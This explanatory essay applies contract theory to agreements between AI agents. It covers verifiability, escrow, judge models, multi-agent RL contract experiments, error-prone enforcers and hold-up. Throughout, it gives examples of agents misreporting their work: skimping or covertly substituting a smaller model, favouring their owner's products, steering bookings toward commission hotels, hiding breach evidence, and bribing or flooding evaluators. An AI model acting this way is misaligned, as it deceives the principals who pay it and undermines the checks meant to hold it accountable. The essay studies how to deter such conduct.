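# Observability and Verifiability of Compliance in Contracts Between AI Agents

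## What an enforcer must be able to see

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by searching, booking, paying, or writing and running code. A contract between two such agents is an agreement that attaches payments or penalties to what the agents do or to what happens. One agent agrees to do some work, the other agrees to pay for it, and an enforcer applies the payments and penalties. The enforcer may be a court, an arbitrator, a judge model (a language model that decides what an agreement covers or whether a party kept it) or a short program that holds a deposit. Economists have studied such agreements between people and firms for half a century in a field called contract theory, which supplies most of the terms below.

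Agents hire other agents for much the same reasons that firms hire other firms. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial report by delegating the search for filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth. Plain instructions may be enough if all four have the same owner, but agents with different owners can have conflicting interests. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a hired shopping agent that favours its own provider's products, while the client cannot inspect how it chooses. An instruction forbidding this has limited effect, because text alone cannot make an agent comply.

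Take a buyer agent that needs a set of records checked for errors, and a supplier agent that offers to check them. Both are self-interested, which means only that each picks whatever gives it the higher payoff. If the buyer pays first, the supplier does best to keep the money and do nothing. If the supplier works first, the buyer does best to take the report and keep the money. Each can foresee the other's move, so the job never starts, although it would have left both better off. This stalemate is an equilibrium: a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An enforcer changes the payoffs, so that working and paying can become the equilibrium instead. A purely selfish agent therefore has a reason to bind itself, since otherwise nobody will deal with it. (Two agents that expect to meet again may manage without an enforcer. An agreement that rests on the value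 of future dealings is a relational agreement.)

### Something to take away

An enforcer needs someone or something to penalize. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based market among agents, starts from the premise that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify. It would replace the court with a smart contract, which is code on a blockchain that holds the money and pays out when set conditions are met. The premise is a little too strong, because the people or companies behind an agent may remain liable for what it does, as Ciliberto and colleagues note. But few owners will go to court over a job worth a few dollars, and it is easier to collect the money beforehand.

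That money can come from the buyer or the supplier. In an escrow, the buyer deposits the fee and the enforcer releases it once the work is done. With a bond, the supplier posts money or another asset in advance and forfeits it if found in breach. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines the two. The requesting agent locks up the fee, the working agent posts collateral, and an evaluator checks the evidence of the work against the signed agreement.

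Without a bond, the supplier often has little to lose. Limited liability caps what an enforcer can take from a party. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents the standard model, in which the cap is zero. Money flows only from the buyer to the supplier, so the worst outcome for a supplier is doing the work unpaid. A bond raises the cap by the amount of the bond, but it does not help establish whether a breach took place.

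### Observable and verifiable

A fact is observable if the other party to the contract sees it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to the enforcer. In their 1987 survey chapter, *The theory of contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom make this distinction central to their explanation of why contracts fail. Two parties may both know that the goods are bad or that an investment was foolish, but have trouble conveying this to outsiders such as a court.

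The records job offers a case of each kind.

The supplier's delivery of its report can be both seen and proved. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent commerce on the Ethereum blockchain (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the supplier submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). Both the buyer and the program that holds the fee can see the submission.

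Sometimes both parties can see a fact that neither can prove to the enforcer. Both agents may recognise that a report is slapdash, yet be unable to express this in terms the enforcer can apply. In Hart and Holmstrom's buyer–seller example, a court can establish whether the buyer accepted or rejected the goods, but not whether they were satisfactory. Online purchases can produce the same problem. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports a pilot in which an agent was trying to book a stay and had the only record of the terms on the merchant's page. The merchant presumably knew what its page displayed, but in a dispute the only evidence would be the agent's notes, because the payment protocols sign the transaction and not the decision that led to it. Such gaps also make hold-up possible, in which one party presses for better terms after the other has sunk its costs.

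Some breaches can be proved only after an audit. For example, a buyer may pay for a report written by a large model while the supplier quietly runs a smaller one, and the result may look much the same. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues on auditing whether a provider serves the model it advertises. An audit is a check that reveals a party's action or private information, at a cost and perhaps with error. It can raise a false alarm about a party that complied, or miss a real breach.

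Some facts are known to only one party, such as how hard the supplier worked. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend on a task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing). The party that pays cannot see either choice and must infer them from results. Economists call such choices hidden actions and distinguish them from hidden information, which here would be the supplier's private knowledge that these records are unusually messy.

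The supplier's choice of model is hidden when nobody has a test for it, but can be proved once someone has a test and is willing to pay for it. Whether a fact is verifiable therefore depends on the means available for checking it. A fact can also be verifiable without being observable to the buyer. ERC-8183 allows the evaluator to be a program that checks a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that establishes a claim without disclosing the data behind it. With such a proof, the enforcer could verify something that the buyer never sees.

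### One fact before three enforcers

Suppose the contract requires the supplier to check the records "with care".

A court can consider more than any other enforcer, including witness testimony and what people in the trade would call careful. But it is slow and expensive, and it still needs terms that an outsider can apply. Hart and Holmstrom remark that a clause requiring "good" quality may be almost meaningless.

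A program can enforce a contract quickly and cheaply, but it can observe very little. The one in ERC-8183 (Crapis and colleagues) can establish by itself that the buyer deposited the budget, that the supplier submitted something and that the deadline has passed, but it does not examine the work. It marks a job "completed" only if an evaluator, whom the buyer names when creating the job, approves it. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of such systems, credits ERC-8183 with recording who gave the verdict and leaves the evidence of quality to the evaluator.

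Two details in the draft standard can leave a supplier unpaid for good work. First, the buyer may name itself as the evaluator. The stated reason for having an evaluator is to prevent the buyer from unilaterally taking its money back once the work is in, but a buyer that is its own evaluator can read the report, reject it and collect the refund. Second, the money also goes back to the buyer if no verdict arrives before the deadline.

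A judge model can handle some of the cases that fall between a court and a program. In the main example in Ciliberto and colleagues, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, with 300 euros in escrow. The hired agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may disclose the passport only to the designated consulate and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, it must supply a formal proof that the action respects these clauses. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails, so this enforcer prevents breaches instead of punishing them.

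A program can check budgets and recipients, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a hotel is good. The parties therefore agree on a model and a prompt at signing, and they treat the model's rating, based on photos and reviews, as the truth. In the sample session, the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The program refuses the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the first answer was recorded.

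The arrangement works, but it makes only the rating verifiable. Whether the hotel suits the family is as uncertain as before, and if the model misjudges, the program will enforce the misjudgement. The definition of "verifiable" depends on what satisfies the enforcer, which can be something false. Some parties will try to exploit this. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists suppliers that bribe the evaluator, attackers that flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, and a single owner that runs both the supplier and its judge.

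It might be possible to prove in court that the supplier did the records job "with care", but at a cost far above the fee. A judge model could assess this from the report and the supplier's logs, provided the logs are genuine. A program could not evaluate the phrase.

### Incomplete contracts

An incomplete contract leaves some situations unaddressed or rests on facts that the enforcer cannot establish. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. Hart and Holmstrom attribute this to the costs of foreseeing what might happen, agreeing on what to do about it, writing the agreement clearly enough to be enforceable, and going to court. The parties rationally leave out many contingencies because each is unlikely and it is cheaper to wait and see, and they miss others because nobody thought of them.

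*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) brought this body of theory into AI research. Its starting point is the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Real agreements fall short of this ideal even when they look finished. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. The paper compares the contract with a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome when an AI system is trained. Designers cannot foresee every case. They also cannot always express what they want in a form that the system can learn from, which is the paper's counterpart to an unverifiable clause.

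Their best-known illustration, which they borrow from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase. Her contract is just as incomplete, but she can expect a court, an employer or the neighbours to treat breaking the vase as a violation of an implied term.

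In all of this, one party is human, and the "contract" is a reward function that a designer writes for a machine. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to language models, but the model's counterpart is still a developer or user. At least two things change when both parties are AI agents with different owners. First, neither can rewrite the other's rewards, so an enforcer has to do what a designer does by retraining. Second, the parties can bargain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set aside some of the economists' explanations for gaps in contracts, such as a party staying silent about a contingency to protect its private information, because machines do not bargain with their designers over the reward function. A buyer agent and a supplier agent can bargain over a contract, and either may see an advantage in leaving a gap.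 It is also an open question whether anyone would impose an implied term, like the one about the vase, on two programs, and whether the programs would anticipate it.

### The records job in numbers

The supplier can work carefully or skimp, which means doing the least work that still produces a report. A good result is worth 100 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing.

| | Careful work | Skimped work |
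|---|---|---|
| Cost to the supplier | 20 | 5 |
| Probability of a good result | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average value to the buyer | 90 | 60 |
| Average value less cost | 70 | 55 |

Both agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs. The supplier chooses the way of working that gives it the higher expected payment minus cost. The buyer knows this when it sets the terms. Delivery is verifiable throughout.

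If care is verifiable too, the buyer can offer 20 for proven careful work and nothing otherwise. Careful work then leaves the supplier with 20 − 20 = 0, skimping with −5, and refusing the job with 0. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that the agent settles ties in favour of the party that pays, so the supplier accepts and works carefully. A fee one cent higher would also remove the tie. The buyer keeps 90 − 20 = 70.

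Now suppose the enforcer can establish only delivery. The contract can then offer only a flat fee F on delivery, which gives the supplier F − 20 for careful work and F − 5 for skimped work. The supplier earns 15 more by skimping whatever the fee, so no flat fee can induce careful work. A buyer that pays 20 in the hope of careful work still gets skimped work, worth 60, and is left with 60 − 20 = 40. The sensible fee is 5, which just covers the cost of skimped work and leaves the buyer 60 − 5 = 55.

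A bad result is four times as likely after skimped work (probability 0.4) as after careful work (0.1). Because careful work can also end badly, a buyer that sees only the result can suspect skimping but can't prove it. Experiments in which learning agents sign contracts while every action is visible correspond to the first case, where the buyer keeps 70. In the second case, as long as payment can depend only on delivery, proof of care would be worth 15 to the buyer, so an audit that costs more than 15 per job is not worth commissioning.

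## Contract experiments in which every action is seen

Many experiments on contracts between learning agents assume the first of these cases. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study social dilemmas, situations in which self-interested choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. The records job without an enforcer is a small example. They let agents sign a contract before playing and prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, selfish agents will end up doing what is best for the group. They then train agents to see how far this happens in practice.

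### The game and the contract

The setting is a Markov game. At each step, the world is in some state s and every agent picks an action. The combined actions, a, move the world to the next state, possibly with some randomness, and agent i receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a). Each agent cares about its total reward over time, but counts a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In a fully observable Markov game, every agent sees the whole state.

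A contract adds a transfer θᵢ(s, a) to each agent's reward, so that agent i now receives

Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), with θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ = 0.

The transfers sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. The transfers can depend on the state and on every agent's action.

Signing takes place before the game starts:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a permitted set.
2. The other agents accept or reject it. A single refusal is enough to kill it.
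3. The agents play. If all of them accepted, the transfers apply at every step. Otherwise they play for their original rewards.

The buyer's offer of 20 for careful work on the records would be such a contract. The supplier would choose how to work, knowing that payment would follow automatically.

Penalties in these contracts apply automatically, and Christoffersen and colleagues remark that their model has no concept of breaking a contract. An agent that has signed can still take any action it likes. If it takes one that the contract penalizes, it loses the reward at once, and in that sense it has performed the contract by paying. It cannot withhold the payment, dispute what it did or leave with the money. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, describes signing as a binding modification of every agent's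 objective function. This is much closer to a designer rewriting a machine's reward function than to a court hearing a case. The enforcer is part of the environment, has full information, costs nothing and makes no mistakes.

### Why every equilibrium is jointly optimal

The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every agent's plan remains its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent vowing to reject every contract that gives it less than half the gains. Once an offer has been made, rejecting it would only hurt the agent that made the threat.

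Under the theorem's conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the sum of the agents' original rewards. The argument has a bargaining part and an enforcement part.

The records job can illustrate the bargaining part. Careful work creates a total of 70 and skimped work 55, and both agents get 0 if there is no deal. When the buyer proposes, it can keep everything the job creates, because the supplier will accept any deal that leaves it with at least 0. The buyer therefore proposes careful work, which creates more. If the supplier proposes instead, it also proposes careful work but asks for 90, which gives it the full 70 and leaves the buyer with 0.

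The same reasoning applies with more agents. If the total reward under a contract is W and the other agents would collect a total of D without one, they will not sign for less than D, so the proposer can keep at most W − D. The proposer cannot change D, so it can raise its own share only by raising W, and it would be a mistake to propose a contract that leaves W below its maximum.

This works only if some contract can bring about the best joint behaviour. The proof uses a forcing contract, which names the jointly best action for every agent in every state and penalises every other action so heavily that no agent gains by deviating. If all rewards in a single step lie between −R and R, an agent that deviates can gain at most 2R/(1 − γ) over the rest of the game. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 200. Usually a far smaller penalty will do, but the proof puts no limit on what an agent can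 be made to pay. An agent with limited liability and a bond of 5 could not credibly sign such a contract.

The 2023 conference version of the paper also requires deviations to be detectable, meaning that any departure from the agreed action must be visible in the next state. If the state of the records job includes a complete log of which records the supplier opened and for how long, skimping visibly changes the next state and the penalty can apply. If the state records only that the report was delivered, careful and skimped work lead to the same next state, so the contract cannot penalize skimping. If the state also includes the report's quality, a bad report is grounds for suspicion but does not prove a deviation. The theorem does not cover hidden actions of this kind.

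The two published versions handle this limit differently. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), states the optimality result for all fully observable Markov games, given a sufficiently rich space of contracts. It adds a second result that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, which holds for any space of contracts and even when agents see only part of the state. The revised text also uses the term "contractible features" for the aspects of play on which a contract's transfers can depend.

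The second result is that the larger of the two sets of contracts supports at least as much total reward as the smaller. It does not guarantee that the best contract in the larger set comes close to the best possible behaviour. For the records job, it means only that a contract which can refer to the supplier's logs is no worse than one that can refer only to delivery, which few would dispute. It is useful because it holds without full observation, where the first result does not apply.

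### Five domains and what the enforcer knows in each

A theorem about equilibria does not show whether agents that learn by trial and error will find them. Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents in two single-move games and three simulations that run over many steps. For each, they wrote a family of contracts in advance, and the agents only had to settle the size of the payment.

| Domain | The dilemma | The contract | What the enforcer is given |
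|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting helps the defector and hurts the others more | A defector pays a fine to the others | Every agent's move |
| Public goods | A shared pot benefits everyone, but each agent does better by keeping its own money | Transfers depend on how much an agent puts in | Every agent's contribution |
| Harvest | Apples regrow faster when other apples are near, so greedy picking ruins the orchard | An agent that takes an apple from a sparse patch pays the others | Who took which apple, and how many apples stood around it |
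| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing | The others pay an agent for the pollution it removes | Who removed how much |
| Emergency merge | Cars ahead of an ambulance gain by not giving way | The ambulance pays the cars that let it through | The position of every vehicle |

The last column lists a lot of information, all of which the enforcer gets automatically and without error. In Harvest, the enforcer has to know which agent took which apple and whether the patch was already thin. The simulation computes this exactly because it keeps the location of every apple in memory. Enforcing the same agreement in a real orchard would require cameras, a way to tell pickers apart and an agreed rule for counting neighbouring apples, and the enforcer would still sometimes miscount.

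The contracts also differ in how hard they would be to enforce without such a simulation. The Cleanup contract rewards cleaning the river, so an agent that has done so has every reason to keep proof. The Harvest contract penalizes an action, so the agent with the best evidence of that action has every reason to discard that evidence. This difference has no effect when the enforcer already knows everything, but when the parties have to supply the evidence, a payment for proven good conduct looks much easier to run than a fine for bad conduct, even if the two can be set to give the same incentive.

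The researchers also identified the behaviour that does the damage in Harvest, picking in sparse patches, and wrote it into the contract. The agents then learned how large the transfer for it should be. The experiments are therefore good evidence that learning agents will agree to a helpful transfer and respond to it, but much weaker evidence that agents could work out for themselves which behaviour to contract on.

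Christoffersen and colleagues ran each domain with two, four and eight agents, and compared contracting with three baselines. In the first, agents trained separately with no contract, each for its own reward. In the second, a single learner controlled all the agents and maximised their total reward, which gives an idea of what full cooperation could achieve. In the third, known as gifting, agents could give reward to one another without an agreement.

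The paper plots total reward in charts and gives no table of values, so its findings are more a ranking than a set of effect sizes. Agents with contracts generally reached a higher total than separately trained agents and learned behaviour at or near the joint optimum, except in Harvest with two agents and in the public goods game. Eight agents is also a small number for a market, and Christoffersen's thesis leaves larger groups to future work.

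Learning to use contracts is difficult because an agent has to try many of them, and learn how everyone behaves under each, before it can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The journal version therefore introduces a training method that borrows from techniques for training an agent on several objectives at once. A richer set of contracts allows higher welfare in principle but requires more exploration, which is a reason not to allow every possible contract.

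### Minecraft agents that negotiate in English

Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, applied the idea to language models. They modified Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by prompting a language model. Their version adds a stage in which two agents negotiate a contract in ordinary English, and another in which a judge evaluates the contract and gives the two agents feedback.

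In the Double-Vein scenario, two agents named Gizmo and Glitch mine iron and diamonds. Each piece of iron is worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and each diamond is worth 5 to Glitch. They quickly agree that Gizmo should take all 12 pieces of iron, worth 48, and Glitch all 6 diamonds, worth 30. They then negotiate how many emeralds Gizmo should pay Glitch to even things out. Gizmo offers 10. This would leave 38 for Gizmo and 40 for Glitch, but Glitch forgets to subtract the payment from Gizmo's side, decides that the offer is unfair and asks for 14. Gizmo works out that 9 would give each of them 39. Glitch then asks for 11 because diamonds take extra effort to mine, Gizmo accepts, and they finish with 37 and 41.

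The total is 78 whatever the transfer, so the haggling did not affect it. The gain came from the division of labour, and agents in this scenario reached the socially optimal result with the contracts but not without one. In a second scenario, a Minecraft version of Cleanup, mushrooms regrow only if the river holds fewer than 7 blocks of slime. Both contracts tested beat the baseline. The contract that gave each agent a fixed job did better than the one that had agents switch jobs at regular intervals, because switching wasted time.

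Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and a handful of contracts in two scenarios can't support strong conclusions. Enforcing the contracts depends on who mined what, which the game's software records. Nobody measured Glitch's "extra effort", but Gizmo took the claim on trust, and 2 emeralds moved as a result.

More recent tests of language models also rely on every action being seen. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents in four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Under its contract mechanism, players can agree on zero-sum transfers that depend on their actions, so the enforcer must know those actions to apply the transfers.

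### An enforcer that sometimes misreads

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate their model with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, and the contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, extends this example to an enforcer that can be wrong.

The familiar prison-term payoffs fit these numbers. The table gives one player's payoff, first without the contract and then with it.

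| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, then −1 | −3, then −1.5 |
| Defect | 0, then −1.5 | −2, then −2 |

Without the contract, defecting is better by 1 in both columns. The contract makes cooperating better by 0.5 in both columns, so cooperation becomes dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Now let the enforcer misread each action with probability e. It takes a cooperator for a defector with probability e and a defector for a cooperator with the same probability. A player that defects can expect to pay 1.5(1 − e). A player that cooperates can expect to pay 1.5e, since it sometimes faces a fine for something it did not do. What the other player does, and what the enforcer makes of it, affects both cases equally and drops out. Defecting therefore adds

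1.5(1 − e) − 1.5e = 1.5(1 − 2e)

to a player's expected fines, and cooperation stays dominant only while this exceeds the gain of 1. That requires 1 − 2e to be more than two thirds, so e must be below one in six. With an error rate of 10%, the expected extra fine is 1.2 and the agents cooperate. At 20% it is 0.9 and both defect, although the contract is still in force and the enforcer is right four times out of five.

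A larger fine F fixes this if F(1 − 2e) > 1, which some fine satisfies for any e below one half. When e is exactly one half, no fine helps because the enforcer is no more accurate than chance.

| Error rate e | The fine must exceed | Chance that a payment passes between two cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 18% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 32% |
| 30% | 2.50 | 42% |
| 40% | 5.00 | 48% |
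| 45% | 10.00 | about 50% |

The last column assumes that the enforcer's two readings err independently, so exactly one of two cooperators is wrongly fined with probability 2e(1 − e). These mistaken payments cancel out on average, so each cooperator still expects −1, as with a perfect enforcer. For agents that care only about averages, errors do not lower expected payoffs as long as the fine can be raised to match the error rate, because a mistaken fine goes to the other player and leaves their combined payoff unchanged.

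Players' ability to pay limits the error rates at which cooperation is dominant. If the most a player can lose is L, the error rate e must be below ½(1 − 1/L). That means below one in three with a bond of 3 and below 40% with a bond of 5. At an error rate of 45%, each player would have to risk more than 10 in every round to gain 1 from cooperation, and any risk-averse agent would probably stay out.

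The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If the enforcer raises a false alarm with probability p and misses a breach with probability q, the condition becomes F(1 − p − q) > 1. With the original fine of 1.5, p and q must sum to less than one third, so even an enforcer that never accuses a compliant player fails to deter defection if it misses a third of breaches. A party that plans to defect can also raise q by hiding the breach, so assuming a fixed error rate probably overstates how well enforcement works.

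The bargaining part of the theorem still holds. The proposer keeps whatever the others don't need in order to sign, so it wants the contract with the highest total among those that will work, provided the parties can make whatever side payments the deal requires. The other part, the guarantee that this contract brings about the best joint behaviour, can fail. It holds with a perfect enforcer, and in this Prisoner's Dilemma it also holds with an error-prone one if fines have no limit. If the enforcer makes errors and fines are capped, the agents may do no better than with no contract. Errors about which member of a group deviated would complicate matters further.

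### When the contract cannot tell situations apart

Seeing every action is not always enough either, because the right action may depend on circumstances that the enforcer cannot establish. Suppose some batches of records are messy and others clean, and only the supplier can tell which. On a messy batch, care costs the supplier 35 more than skimping and adds 60 to the value of the report. On a clean batch, it costs 15 more and adds 5. Care is therefore worth taking only on messy batches. Suppose also that the enforcer sees without error whether the supplier took care, so the contract can pay a premium for it.

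To get care on a messy batch, the premium has to be at least 35. To get the cheaper method on a clean batch, it can be at most 15. No premium does both. If half the batches are messy, the best choice is a premium of 35, which buys care every time and wastes 10 on every clean batch, or 5 per job on average. (Payment based on the value of the report could avoid the loss, if the enforcer were able to establish that value.)

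Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, state this problem in general form. They group together all the states of the world that a contract cannot distinguish, and call a group incontractible if no single set of actions is best in every state in it. They prove that self-interested agents then lose some welfare under every available mechanism, whatever its fines, bonuses or restrictions. The proof also assumes that, under each mechanism, there are states with positive probability in which no jointly best set of actions is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the result is only as strong as the case for it. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails where a contract can cover everything, which they consider unrealistic, or where unbounded transfers can depend on the right outcome. The theorem of Christoffersen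 and colleagues holds under roughly these conditions, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Huang and colleagues propose making up the loss by building agents that put some weight on the welfare of others. In one set of games from their experiments with language-model agents, each visible move comes with a level of effort that nobody can observe. Altruistic agents did better in these games than selfish ones, even under the best contract available. The contracts the models agreed on by themselves also fell well short of that best contract.

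## Breaches both parties see and neither can prove

In the experiments above, the enforcer could make a payment depend on anything the simulation kept in memory. Outside a simulation, the enforcer will be unable to verify some of what both parties observe. Suppose that, before starting on the records, the supplier can adapt to the buyer's data by learning its odd date formats and which apparent duplicates are separate customers. This costs the supplier 10 and adds 16 to the value of its work for the buyer, a net gain of 6. The buyer can tell from the first few pages whether the supplier has done it, but the enforcer can't.

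If a contract promised the supplier 12 for adapting, the buyer could deny that the supplier had adapted, or the supplier could claim the money without adapting. If the buyer paid in advance, the supplier would keep the payment and skip the work. So the two leave the price open and bargain once the adaptation is finished, when the supplier has already spent its 10. The adaptation is worth 16 if they reach a deal and nothing if they don't, because nobody else wants it. If they bargain on equal terms, each gets 8. The supplier can foresee that it would spend 10 to get 8, so it does not adapt, and the gain of 6 is lost.

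This is hold-up in its standard form. The buyer need not be especially greedy, because an even split of 16 is a reasonable bargain once the 10 has gone. (A relational agreement might avoid it.)

### Control as a bargaining position

Grossman and Hart (1986) assumed that no contract could pay for such an investment directly, and asked who should own the assets involved. In their theory, the owner of an asset has the residual control right, which is the right to decide everything about its use that the contract leaves open. Ownership changes what each party has left if bargaining fails, and therefore how much each can ask for, but it does not help anyone prove that the supplier adapted.

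Suppose the adaptation takes the form of a tuned set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the contract lets the supplier keep them and sell their use to others. Another firm with similar records would pay x. In an even split, each party gets what it could have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds, so the supplier now gets

x + (16 − x)/2 = 8 + x/2.

The supplier gets more than its cost of 10 if x is more than 4. If x is 6, the supplier gets 11 and adapts, and the buyer keeps 5. This holds even if the other firm never buys anything. If the buyer controls the weights, or if they are useless without the buyer's data, x is zero and the supplier gets 8 again.

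Giving the supplier control of the tuned system takes that control away from the buyer, which may also have an investment to make. Suppose the buyer can spend 4 on documenting its data, which adds a further 7 in value. If the buyer controls the system, it could get 3 of that 7 by working with someone else. If the supplier controls it, the documentation is worth nothing to the buyer without that supplier.

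| Who controls the tuned system | Supplier's return on adapting (cost 10) | Buyer's return on documenting (cost 4) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 11, so it adapts | 3.5, so it does not document | 6 |
| Buyer | 8, so it does not adapt | 5, so it documents | 3 |
| Both, each with a veto | 8, so it does not adapt | 3.5, so it does not document | 0 |

No arrangement secures both gains, which would total 9. Grossman and Hart advise giving control to the party whose investment matters more, here the supplier. Hart and Moore (1990) extended the analysis to many people and many assets. They concluded, among other things, that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner, and that giving two parties a veto over one asset is generally a mistake.

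In an earlier paper on renegotiation by Hart and Moore (1988), the parties can fix a price in advance but cannot commit to keeping it. A court can establish whether they traded, but not who refused if they didn't. If the agreed price would lead one party to refuse a worthwhile trade, they will change the price. Because they expect this, they invest too little.

For AI agents, the assets to allocate would be the data, the adapted system and the right to sell that system to others, though the legal owners will usually be the people or firms behind the agents. Software fits the theory less well than a factory does, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. If the buyer gets a working copy before it pays, it already has the full 16 and no reason to pay. The supplier is left with the 6 it could earn elsewhere, which does not cover its cost. The supplier does better to keep the weights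 on its own servers and sell access. The right to sell elsewhere also carries a risk that the table leaves out, because the weights may contain traces of the buyer's data and the firm most likely to want them is a competitor with similar records.

### A game in place of proof

So far, a fact that only the two parties know has been useless to the enforcer. Moore and Repullo (1988) gave reasons to doubt that it must be, and Maskin and Tirole (1999) turned the result against the theory of incomplete contracts. An enforcer that can't see whether the supplier adapted can still record what the parties say about it, and can run a procedure in which lying does not pay. The argument needs six premises:

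1. Both parties know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge.
2. The enforcer can record the parties' announcements.
3. The fact affects what at least one party wants, so that there is an offer this party would take if the fact were one way and refuse if it were the other.
4. The enforcer can impose fines that are large enough, and the parties can pay them.
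5. At every stage, each party picks whatever gives it the higher payoff, and expects the other to do the same.
6. The parties cannot cancel or rewrite the procedure once it is under way.

If all six hold, the contract can make payments depend on the announcements, and the announcements will be true. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) point out in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* that there would then be little point in comparing second-best arrangements, as the theory of ownership does, because the parties could have the best one.

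The third premise limits which breaches the procedure can reveal. Whether the supplier adapted affects what its service is worth to the buyer today, so an offer to sell that service can test whether it did. If the supplier broke a promise last month and the breach doesn't affect what either party wants now, no offer will reveal it. The optimality theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which lets contracts penalise any visible deviation, would therefore only partly apply to an enforcer that sees only messages.

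Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through an example from Hart and Moore. A seller has a good that costs nothing to produce. It is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. Both parties know which it is and no court does. They want the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth, and they agree on the following game:

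1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", it pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept the announcement, in which case the buyer pays 10, or challenge it.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

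| | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0 | −4 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 4 | 0 |
| Buyer says "low", is challenged and buys at 6 | −1 | −5 |
| Buyer says "low", is challenged and refuses | −2 | −4 |
| Seller's payoff from accepting "low" | 10 | 10 |
| Seller's payoff from challenging "low" | 15 | −4 |

The offer at 6 reveals whether a challenged buyer lied. The buyer has paid its fine either way, so it compares only buying with the coin toss. If the good is worth 14, buying it for 6 leaves 8 and the toss is worth 7, so a buyer that lied accepts. If the good is worth 10, buying leaves 4 and the toss is worth 5, so a buyer that told the truth refuses. The −4 in the last row is that 5 less the fine. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth. A buyer with a high-quality good can foresee that lying will leave it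 with −1 and honesty with 0, so it tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

The same kind of game can solve the supplier's problem. The buyer pays 12 if it announces that the supplier adapted and nothing if it denies this. If the supplier challenges a denial, the buyer pays a fine of 5 and may then buy the adapted service for 8. If the buyer refuses, it does not get the service, and the supplier also pays 5. When the supplier has adapted, the buyer is left with 16 − 12 = 4 if it admits this and 16 − 8 − 5 = 3 if it denies it and is challenged. When the supplier has not adapted, the buyer will not pay 8 for a service it would not receive, so the supplier would lose 5 by challenging. The supplier can now expect to receive 12 for adapting, which costs it 10, so it adapts.

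### A small doubt about what the other party saw

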